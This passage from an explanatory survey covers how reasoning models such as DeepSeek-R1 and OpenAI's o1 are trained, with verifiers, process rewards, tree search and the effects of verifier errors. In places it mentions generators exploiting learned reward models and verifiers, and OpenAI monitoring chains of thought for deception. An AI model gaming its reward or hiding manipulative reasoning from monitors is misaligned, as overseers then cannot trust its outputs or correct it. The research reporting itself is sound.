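R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers built R1 in several stages, starting again from the base model. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, they fine-tuned on filtered solutions and general writing. The final round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based checks for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives the scores at each stage, with "Dev" marking the intermediate versions.

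| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Codeforces programming rating | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Filtered solutions and general writing | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
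| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

R1's extra training stages raised the AIME score by less than two points over R1-Zero and lowered the science score. They mainly helped with programming and general requests. Training on final answers alone could therefore produce most of R1's mathematical ability.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

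The researchers also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for not using them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the generator learns to exploit a trained reward model, and retraining that model to keep up takes more computation. They found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

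Their tree search followed AlphaZero closely. They prompted the generator to mark its reasoning steps with tags, ran Monte Carlo tree search with a pre-trained value model, trained both models on the answers it found, and repeated the process. To keep the tree manageable, they limited how far each node could expand, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, but they could not train one precise enough for the generator to keep improving. Search could still improve a model's answers after training.

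Guo and colleagues caution that these failures do not rule out either approach as a way to produce a good reasoning model. They made both attempts early in the project and give no scores for them. Plain reinforcement learning also failed in their first experiments, which used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models' responses became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. If they tested step rewards and tree search on the same small models, size may partly explain why those methods failed.

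Moonshot AI independently developed a similar design and published it the same month. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) used no tree search, value model or process reward model, and their model scored 77.5% on AIME. They treat a long chain of thought as a search within the text, and argue that a value model could interfere with it. Suppose a generator solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 by squaring both sides, finds that the resulting quadratic has an extra root, and goes back to expand the bracket. A value model might penalise the squaring step. But the whole rollout is a useful example of recovering from a poor choice, and a reward for the final answer reinforces all of it.

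In the DeepSeek supplement, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that writes short solutions, scored 9.3% on AIME with one attempt and only 13.4% with a vote over 64 attempts. Searching within a long chain of thought can add more because the model can return to an earlier idea and revise it, whereas separate attempts cannot build on one another.

### Tree search with small models

The best case for an AlphaZero-style loop comes from *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Its generator writes each step as a sentence with a piece of Python code, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes this as verifying the steps, though code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. The verifier learns from pairs of better and worse steps, so steps don't need exact scores. The researchers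 searched for solutions to 747,000 problems, trained the generator and verifier on the results, and repeated the process for four rounds.

With search guided by this verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the MATH competition problems rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, and a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model's rose from 41.4% to 86.4%. The Qwen version also solved 53.3% of AIME problems. These scores reflect both better training and search at answering time. In a later comparison that allowed one attempt per problem, the trained Qwen generator scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 26.7% on AIME, so training accounts for roughly 20 of the 31 points gained on MATH, and search accounts for the rest.

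DeepSeek found a simpler way to improve a small model, which was to train it to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 92.8% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on AIME in a single attempt, slightly better than Guan and colleagues' model with search. But this method requires a much stronger model to imitate, which *rStar-Math* did not need. Some systems use tree search in training only to collect step labels, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes.

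### Training the verifier alongside the generator

In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to keep step rewards reliable by training the verifier together with the generator. Both started as 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with the verifier the weaker of the two at mathematics. The verifier writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends on formatting and on whether the verdict matches the answer key, so training it requires no step labels. The generator gets three updates for every one the verifier gets.

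If a solution has K steps, each step earns the generator +1/K when the verifier judges it correct and −1/K when it doesn't. After normalising these rewards, the method adds up those for the current and later steps to get a token's step advantage. It then combines the two kinds of advantage:

A = (1 − α)A_outcome + αA_step.

The size of α matters when the verifier disagrees with the answer key. Suppose a token in a correct solution has an outcome advantage of +1, but the verifier wrongly rejects several later steps, giving the token a step advantage of −2.5. With α = 0.1, the total is +0.65, so training still makes the token more probable. With α = 0.5, the total is −0.75, so training makes the token less probable even though the solution is correct. With GRPO, Zha and colleagues lowered α from 0.1 to 0.001 to reduce the generator's incentive to exploit the verifier later in training.

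After 200 generator updates, the method averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with final-answer rewards. It matched GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 after only 60 updates, and it helped about as much with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the most striking gains come from very few problems. On the 30-problem AIME 2025, for example, accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, which means six correct answers instead of three.

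The researchers also tested a frozen verifier, which doesn't learn during training. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, for which a program could label every step. The generator made no progress for the first 20 updates because the step rewards were misleading. It improved as α fell, but still finished behind a generator trained without a verifier. When the verifier was trained too, it quickly learned to reject everything, because most solutions early in training are wrong. This continued until the researchers gave more weight to its judgements of correct solutions.

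### Using the verifier's comments instead of its scores

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that step rewards are hard to keep in line with the final outcome, even when the verifier trains alongside the generator. A single score also doesn't identify what went wrong, since a sign error and a misread question may receive the same score but need different corrections. The method therefore uses the verifier's written comments and bases every reward on the final answer.

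When a solution fails and the verifier correctly rejects it, the system finds the first step that the verifier marked as wrong. The generator then restarts from that step and, separately, from every earlier one. Its prompt includes the preceding steps and the verifier's comments. Restarting earlier helps if the verifier misidentified the first wrong step, or if a valid but unhelpful earlier step led to the failure. GRPO then compares the new attempts by their final answers. If misleading comments make all the attempts fail, the generator learns nothing from those attempts.

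After 200 generator updates with the Qwen model, the new method averaged 51.1% on the five mathematics benchmarks and *RL Tango* averaged 46.1%. The gains were smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, where GRPO scored 32.3%, *RL Tango* 33.5% and the new method 36.0%. The researchers tested the parts of the method separately with the Qwen model on MATH-500.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with final-answer rewards | 74.6% |
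| Restart at the flagged step, without comments | 74.8% |
| Restart at the flagged step, with comments | 78.5% |
| Restart at every step up to the flagged one, without comments | 79.1% |
| Restart at every step up to the flagged one, with comments | 84.6% |
| The same, with step rewards added | 82.6% |

Step rewards lowered accuracy by two points, or ten problems out of 500, which is too small a difference to prove that they do harm. Restarting from several places has a clearer benefit, since it added 4.5 points even without comments. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from problems the generator has always failed, but 6.8% of the restarted attempts at these problems succeeded.

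### Branching rollouts during training

Restarting from an earlier step provides part of tree search without a step-scoring model. Suppose the generator writes two half-length openings and completes each one four times. Because the completions share openings, this produces eight complete solutions while generating only as much text as five. If three completions of the first opening succeed and only one of the second does, that is direct evidence that the first opening is better. Collecting this evidence requires only an answer checker, and the estimated success rates are always those of the current generator.

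Branching doesn't change which steps deserve credit, since reinforcement learning on final answers already rewards each step, on average, by its advantage. Shared openings can make the estimate of that advantage less noisy, but four completions are still a small sample, and solutions with a common opening are less varied than independent ones. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (September 2026) adapts such trees to problem difficulty to widen the range of reasoning the generator can produce.

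### When step rewards pay off

Step rewards can improve training. They helped with all three algorithms in *RL Tango*, and Setlur and colleagues' advantage rewards raised accuracy and reduced the number of samples needed. A weak verifier can cancel the benefit, as happened in the frozen-verifier experiment. This is consistent with DeepSeek's concern about the resources needed for retraining, because a verifier has to keep learning as the generator changes to stay useful.

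Step rewards are much less certain to help at R1's scale. *RL Tango* and *STRIDE* compared methods after 200 generator updates on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. R1-Zero received 10,400 updates and is nearly a hundred times larger. GRPO may catch up with a method that learns faster at first. Both comparisons also matched the number of generator updates, not the total computation. The verifier writes a check of each rollout, and GRPO could have used that computation to generate more rollouts. R1's long, self-correcting solutions are also harder to divide into steps than the tagged ones in *RL Tango*.

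A model does not need step rewards just because it is small. DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model failed to improve with plain reinforcement learning, but in a later experiment a mathematics-trained Qwen model of the same size reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its standard version. The second model may have improved because it already solved enough problems for final-answer rewards to work. Step rewards and restarts help most when correct solutions are rare but the verifier can still identify a good step.

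## What is publicly known about how OpenAI's o1 works?

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini. The company has described the training only in general terms, so public accounts also draw on remarks by its staff and outsiders' guesses. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in a long chain of thought. Staff remarks make it very likely that o1 answers by writing one such chain, without a separate verifier guiding it. OpenAI has not said whether the training rewarded individual steps.

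### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches o1 to use its chain of thought productively. It reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI calls the training process highly data-efficient but does not say how many problems or rollouts it used, or what the model was rewarded for.

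One chart in the post shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam, rising with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and another shows it rising with the computation spent on thinking. Both use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. If doubling the thinking added five points, for example, adding ten would take four times the original computation.

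The *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report from December 2024, lists the kinds of text used in pre-training, including public web data, scientific literature, paywalled material from partners and datasets that OpenAI made itself. The list does not cover the problems used for reinforcement learning. The card mentions an "RLHF alignment step", which suggests that OpenAI also trained o1 on human preferences.

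OpenAI withheld details even from some of the organisations that tested o1 for dangerous behaviour. According to the o1 system card, METR lacked relevant information about the training procedure, and Apollo Research could not see the chain of thought.

### Why OpenAI hides the chain of thought

A separate model summarizes o1's chain of thought, and ChatGPT shows users the summary instead of the original. OpenAI's main argument for hiding the original is based on safety. It wants to be able to monitor the model's thoughts, for example for signs that the model is manipulating a user. It argues that the model must express its thoughts unaltered for this to work, so OpenAI cannot train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. The resulting text may be unsuitable for users, so OpenAI does not show it.

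OpenAI also cites user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the text, and acknowledges that doing so has disadvantages. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Noam Brown compared revealing the thinking process to releasing a model's parameters. The commercial risk is that a competitor could train its own model on the text, much as DeepSeek trained small models on examples generated with R1.

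The safety argument seems to conflict with another result in the launch post. OpenAI reports that teaching the model to reason about its safety rules raised the share of safe responses on a set of difficult harmful prompts from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. The web version of the system card calls this deliberative alignment. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the model to apply the rules while thinking but did not penalise thoughts that broke them.

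OpenAI has tried the monitoring it describes by having GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 responses and their chains of thought. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. Users cannot do the same with the summaries, which may not match the actual reasoning. Blaho (2024), a software engineer who summarised a question session with the o1 team the day after the launch, reported that OpenAI does not guarantee a match.

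### Where a learned scorer appears

OpenAI mentions a "learned scoring function" in two evaluations. It does not say what kind of verifier this was or how it trained it. The launch post gives these scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME exams:

| Method | Average score out of 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 11.1 | 74% |
| Majority vote of 64 samples | 12.5 | 83% |
| Learned scoring function re-ranking 1,000 samples | 13.9 | 93% |

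People quoting o1's results do not always distinguish these methods. OpenAI opens the post by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam, a claim based on the re-ranked score of 13.9. In the October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* at the OpenAI Forum, the researcher Ahmed El-Kishky gave o1's accuracy as 83%, which is the result of the vote. Kaiser used the same figure a year later.

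The rise from 83% to 93% comes from both a new selection method and more samples. OpenAI does not report the result of voting over 1,000 samples, which would separate the two effects. Noam Brown notes in his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), that voting stopped helping an earlier Google model before 100 samples. If o1 behaved similarly, most of the gain came from the scorer.

The other evaluation was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to produce o1-ioi, which had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, reports that the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The system chose which programs to submit using the contest's public tests,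 tests written by the model and a learned scoring function.

Submissions chosen this way scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Selection therefore closed 57 points of the 206-point gap between 50 random submissions and 10,000. OpenAI does not report how much of that gain came from the scorer and how much from the tests.

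In both evaluations, OpenAI used the scorer to choose among finished samples. The results do not show that the same scorer supplied rewards during training, or that a scorer runs inside the product. Re-ranking 1,000 samples requires generating about 1,000 times as much text as a single answer, and OpenAI reports the single-sample score of 74% separately.

### What OpenAI staff have said

In the Forum talk, Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, traced the project to experiments with GPT-3 in 2021. When asked for the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes sold in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms each, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When told to think first, it worked through the steps and reached 322. But prompting alone did not produce long or reliable reasoning, and there was little text to imitate because people rarely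 write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

Rush and Ritter's lecture slides from late 2024, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, quote an OpenAI remark about the discovery that training a model with reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought could work better than training it on chains written by people.

When asked after the Forum talk what thinking meant technically, El-Kishky described the model as "exploring within the context itself", trying ideas in its chain of thought and continuing from the results. Another listener asked how the model decides how much computation to spend on reasoning and searching, and was told that, for now, this is up to the model. Parascandolo also said that training on the same data without changing the algorithm would not have worked as well.

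One listener asked whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on the subject. The speakers replied that o1 also had good results in science, law and programming. They did not say whether OpenAI had used a reward model, so their reply is not evidence either way.

Hunter Lightman, the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also worked on o1. He told Sequoia Capital that his team had built several specialised systems for mathematics, and that a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. Its chains of thought also looked different, because the model would step back when it was stuck. Brown said that researchers had discussed at length how to produce this behaviour. When they tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline, the behaviour emerged without their designing it.

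OpenAI staff also described o1 as a model and "not a system" in the question session after the launch. Blaho and Lambert both recorded the statement. Taken literally, it rules out a separate verifier working alongside the generator, but a single model could still write several candidate steps, score them itself and continue from the best.

Later remarks by OpenAI researchers make it unlikely that o1 branches at every step. In his October 2025 talk, Kaiser said that reasoning models generate one token after another and that making them work in parallel was still a research problem. Brown's slides call chain of thought "inherently serial" and contrast it with parallel methods such as best-of-n and voting. Neither was describing o1 alone, but a model that branched at every step would not fit either description well.

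Kaiser also gave the clearest account of the reward. He said it comes from an answer key or a checker, which matches RLVR. If the answer is a sentence, a verifier can judge whether it means more or less the same as the reference answer. He was explaining how developers trained reasoning models a year after o1's launch, so his account may leave out parts of o1's original training.

### Q* and Strawberry

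Reports of a reasoning project at OpenAI began before o1. In November 2023, days after the company fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the news site The Information reported on a model called Q* that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Reuters reported that the model did mathematics at the level of grade-school students. It also reported that staff had sent the board a letter warning of a dangerous discovery, though Reuters had not been able to review the letter. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* (2023) found that later reporting had not connected the firing to Q*.

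The same article suggested, on indirect evidence, that Q* might combine a language model with AlphaGo-style search. In reinforcement learning, Q traditionally stands for a function that estimates how good an action is, and AlphaGo used such a function. OpenAI had published research on generators and verifiers, which resemble AlphaGo's policy and value networks. It had also just hired Brown, who had built poker programs that relied on search. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q* was probably an attempt at planning.

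*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) records that, by the time of the launch, the rumoured code name was Strawberry. Many people connected the name with a popular test in which language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Brown told Sequoia Capital that this was a coincidence, and Lightman said that someone in the room had been eating strawberries when the project needed a name.

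Jerry Tworek, a researcher who left OpenAI in January 2026, worked on Q* before it became Strawberry and then o1, according to the notes to the interview *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (Core Memory, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* gives the same history. This means o1 developed from Q*, but the project could have changed methods along the way, so o1 may not use tree search even if Q* did.

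### Four hypotheses about the training

Rush and Ritter describe four ways OpenAI might have trained o1. They assume that the finished product is a single language model, that it learned its behaviour without following expert examples, and that an automatic checker was available during training.

| Hypothesis | How it would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those with correct answers | Simple, scalable and successful in earlier research | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; inefficient search |
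| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the samples, then train on the successful ones | Step scores had worked well in earlier research | May not be enough for planning; has to merge generator and verifier into one chain |
| AlphaZero-style search | Search a tree of steps, then train the generator and its guide on the results | The best-known success of reinforcement learning; can use more training compute | Complex and costly; OpenAI's comments and rumours pointed elsewhere |
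| Learning to correct | Find corrections to failed attempts and train on the mistake and correction together | Teaches correction directly and needs only one model afterwards | Complex training with little published evidence |

DeepSeek-R1 has since weakened the main objection to guessing and checking. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try alternatives when trained with rewards for correct answers and formatting. But GRPO, the algorithm used, also trains the model on wrong answers, so this does not show that training only on correct answers would have produced the same behavior.

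The case that o1 used process rewards draws on the chains of thought in OpenAI's post. In one, the lines "Is that a good explanation?" and "Hmm." follow a possible answer. Rush and Ritter suggest that a generative verifier could be merged into the chain of thought in this way. But a model rewarded only for its final answers could also learn to produce checks like these if they led to more correct answers.

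Learning to correct would explain o1's backtracking most directly. The training text could combine a tree search's failed branches and eventual success in one sequence. But a model trained on such sequences could learn to ignore the failed parts, or struggle with its own mistakes if they differed from the examples. Brown's statement that backtracking emerged when the model thought for longer also counts against this hypothesis.

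OpenAI could have combined several of these methods, for example by using tree search to produce early training examples and then training on final answers alone. The finished model would still write a single chain of thought, so observing how it answers is not enough to determine how OpenAI trained it.

### Lambert's two readings

In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in September 2024, Lambert proposed that training had rewarded each reasoning step and that, when answering, o1 wrote several candidates for each step, scored them itself and continued with the best. By December, in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert argued instead that o1 wrote one long chain of thought and had been trained mainly on whether its final answer was correct.

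The original argument relied partly on price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, including the hidden ones, not far below the $75 that Anthropic charged for its large Claude 3 Opus at launch. Lambert thought that o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so the higher price might cover candidate steps that OpenAI generated and discarded. But the price may not reflect OpenAI's costs, because the company had no direct competitor for o1 at the time and could charge more for a better product. Long chains of thought are also expensive to serve because the model has to keep all the earlier text in memory.

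The chart of accuracy against thinking time seemed to be stronger evidence, because OpenAI apparently needed to control how much computation o1 used to draw it, and changing the number of candidate steps would be one way to do that. Lambert later suggested that OpenAI could have made the chart without such a control, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

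But grouping answers by length would not necessarily produce a rising line. Suppose o1 always solves an easy problem in about 1,000 tokens and solves a hard one half the time in about 10,000. The group of longer answers would then be less accurate, even if thinking for longer helped on both problems. Comparing answers to the same problem avoids this, but accuracy still might not rise with length. Agarwal and colleagues found that R1's shorter solutions to hard problems were right more often than its longer ones.

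OpenAI's launch post says that o1 was generally evaluated on "the maximal test-time compute setting", which suggests that OpenAI could control how much compute the model used at test time. The setting could be a limit on length or an instruction about how long to think, so it doesn't necessarily imply search. Lambert also mentions the possibility of such an instruction.

Lambert's first post also treated o1's self-corrections as a sign of search, because ordinary language models tended to persist with their errors. Lambert later saw similar behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert's group trained with automatically checked rewards. When the group continued that training for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. R1-Zero later behaved similarly. Self-correction is therefore poor evidence for step rewards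 or search.

The later reading still includes some step-level feedback. Lambert suspects that when an answer was wrong, OpenAI had another language model find where the reasoning failed and write a better next step for o1 to continue from. This resembles the comment-guided restarts in *STRIDE*. Lambert also says process rewards may have helped create early examples. OpenAI has made no statement supporting these guesses.

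### Why gains from voting do not rule out search

Some outsiders argued that o1 cannot search within a sample, since voting over 64 samples improves its accuracy. They reasoned that if each sample already included a thorough search, drawing more samples should add little.

The argument fails because a search can be unreliable. Suppose a hidden search finds the right answer to a question 60% of the time and otherwise returns one of many different wrong answers. A vote over 64 samples would then be right almost every time. The gain from voting shows only that the samples differ and that the right answer is the most common one. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, for example, guides every solution step by step and still takes a vote at the end.

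According to OpenAI, voting over repeated attempts raised o1's accuracy by about nine points on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting raised o1-preview's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 73.3% to 78.3%. If a large gain from voting meant that a model does not search, these results would imply that o1 searches on science questions but not on mathematics, and that o1-preview searches on neither. A simpler explanation is that o1's errors on the science questions are more consistent, so repeating the attempt does not remove them.

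The better evidence against search in the product is what staff have said about a single model that explores within its own context.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI later tested o3, the successor to o1, on the same six IOI problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 outscored o1-ioi without using o1-ioi's hand-built method for grouping and selecting programs. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

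Part of the checking had moved into the chain of thought. For some problems, o3 wrote a brute-force solution, a simple program that tries every possibility. Such a program is usually too slow to submit but easy to get right, so comparing its output with the fast solution's can reveal errors before submission. OpenAI's researchers report that this strategy emerged during reinforcement learning and partly reproduced the method they had designed for o1-ioi.

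OpenAI ran the o3 test after the contest, using an intermediate version of the model. It still chose 50 samples out of 1,024, though with a much simpler rule, so the result does not show that outside selection had become useless. Because o3 was a stronger model, the comparison also cannot show how much o1-ioi's selection method would have added to it.

Elaborate methods for choosing which programs to submit continued to help other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the first such result with an open-weight model. Their system generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the groups in turn.

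OpenAI also extended how long its models could think after o1. According to Brown, o1 thought for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's 2025 mathematics olympiad model for hours.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The sources of the reward are only partly known. Kaiser described answer keys and checkers, and the system card mentions human preferences, but OpenAI has not said how much each contributed or whether a trained verifier also supplied rewards. Kaiser said in 2025 that reinforcement learning was still limited to verifiable data. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on a podcast interview, Brown rejects the idea that such training improves only mathematics and code, and cites OpenAI's research assistant Deep Research as a counterexample. The two statements are compatible if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Brown's example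 does not show how OpenAI rewarded Deep Research.

OpenAI has also not confirmed whether it used step-level rewards to train o1. Its commitment not to train policies or user preferences into the chain of thought does not cover rewards for correct reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had already trained process reward models at OpenAI, so the company had the expertise to use step-level rewards. But R1 reached similar scores without them.

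Little is known about the training problems beyond their subjects. Kaiser said the models trained on mathematics and coding problems, and on very little data compared with the internet. Rush and Ritter take "data-efficient" to mean a limited set of problems, though it could also mean that the method needed few human labels. Natalie Cone, who runs the OpenAI Forum, said after Kaiser's talk that some early members had contributed to what became the reasoning model, but she did not say whether they wrote problems, solutions or ratings. Lambert had guessed that OpenAI paid skilled annotators to write example chains of thought. Cone's remark is too general to confirm this.

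In the Forum talk, Hongyu Ren said that OpenAI gave reasoning data more weight in o1-mini's pre-training and then used the same reinforcement learning process as for o1. This made the small model strong in science and mathematics but left it with less general knowledge.

OpenAI has not confirmed which model it started from to build o1. *late o1 thoughts* (2024) reports the common belief that o1 is a further-trained version of GPT-4o. Kaiser spoke of starting from "pre-trained models like GPT-4", which is consistent with that belief but does not identify the model.

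OpenAI has not named the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for o1. It could be PPO, something close to GRPO or an unpublished method, with or without a value model and a KL penalty. Lambert infers from the long training runs that OpenAI used strong regularisation, a large and varied set of problems, or both, because reinforcement learning often degrades language models if it runs too long.

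## What happens when the verifier is wrong?

When a verifier makes mistakes, searching a larger pool of solutions can lower accuracy. Training on a faulty verifier's scores can do more lasting damage, because the generator learns to write solutions that the verifier overrates.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a verifier scores 100 equally good solutions with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The solution with the highest score is the one with the largest upward error, typically about 2.5σ. If one solution were better than the rest, it would have to outscore the most overrated of the others to be selected.

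*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this becomes a problem for beam search. It assumes that exactly one of n candidate steps is correct, that this step's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that the verifier adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score.

The chance that a single error exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/2σ²), so about (n − 1) exp(−t²/2σ²) of the wrong candidates have an error above t. The largest error lies near the point where this number falls to 1:

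(n − 1) exp(−t²/2σ²) = 1, which gives t = σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

The top-scoring wrong candidate therefore gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The correct candidate gets no bonus on average, because its score is a single draw. Setting the bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In the experiments, a beam of width k keeps k prefixes and draws k continuations of each, so the pool has k² candidates.

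| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |

These limits are cautious. The approximation overstates the bonus in small pools, giving 1.97σ for seven wrong candidates when the true average is 1.35σ. Search also doesn't become worse than a random choice once the pool passes the limit. With Δ/σ = 2, the correct candidate has the top score about 71% of the time in a pool of eight and about 32% of the time in a pool of 100, where a random choice would find it 1% of the time.

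The assumption that only one candidate is correct matters even more. If a fixed share of the pool is correct instead, accuracy rises with the size of the pool under the same kind of noise, because the higher a very high score is, the stronger the evidence that the candidate is correct. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that more correct candidates would make selection easier and treat their limit as a lower bound.

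Accuracy falls as the pool grows only if the verifier's errors are worse than this kind of noise. This can happen when the scores of wrong solutions vary more than those of correct ones. Suppose half the solutions are correct and score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. In a pool of ten, the top score is about 3.2 among correct solutions and 2.3 among wrong ones. In a pool of 1,000, the top scores are about 5.0 and 6.1, so the system usually returns a wrong solution. Such errors could explain why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond about 400 candidates.

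### The same search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They scored steps either by perplexity, which measures how improbable the generator finds its own text (lower is better), or with the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd*. The table compares a beam of width 4, which chooses among 16 candidates at each step, with a single sample.

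| Generator | Scored by perplexity | Scored by the process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while the process reward model raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. If the runs are treated as independent, each gain is about twice its standard error. Llama's loss is about 1.5 times its standard error and Mistral's about 1.2 times, so either loss could be due to chance.

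On one biology question, the search rejected a path to the right answer because a path to a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. In 44% of Mistral's 2,770 selections in biology, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. The researchers suggest checking for such small margins before widening a beam, because they can mean the scorer is choosing almost at random. But two candidates may also have similar scores because they are equally good.

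The experiment supports the general claim that the scorer determines whether wider search helps. It does not test the formula, because the researchers did not measure Δ or σ. They also stopped at width 4, where one run on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor. Accuracy with the process reward model was highest at that width, so they did not observe the predicted decline with a trained scorer.

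### A ceiling on repeated sampling

A verifier that only passes or fails solutions limits search in a simpler way. Suppose a system draws programs until one passes the unit tests. A share p of the generator's programs are correct, all of these pass, and a share f of the wrong ones pass too. The probability that the accepted program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If 5% of wrong programs pass, the ceiling depends on the generator as follows.

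| Programs that are correct | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 97% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 29% |

On a problem the generator cannot solve, every accepted program is wrong, and with enough attempts the system will almost certainly accept one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined the ceiling that false positives put on resampling in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), by running more thorough tests on programs that had passed a coding benchmark's tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, and no amount of resampling let a weak enough model match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. According to Dalal and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that false positives from process reward models, which are trained verifiers, also limit best-of-n, however many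 solutions the generator writes.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a six-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They optimised a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the larger reward model's score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's rose at first and then fell.

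The researchers related the larger model's score to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The improvement over the starting model followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. With best-of-n, the improvement peaks at d = α/2β and has disappeared by d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training labels generally raised the peak.

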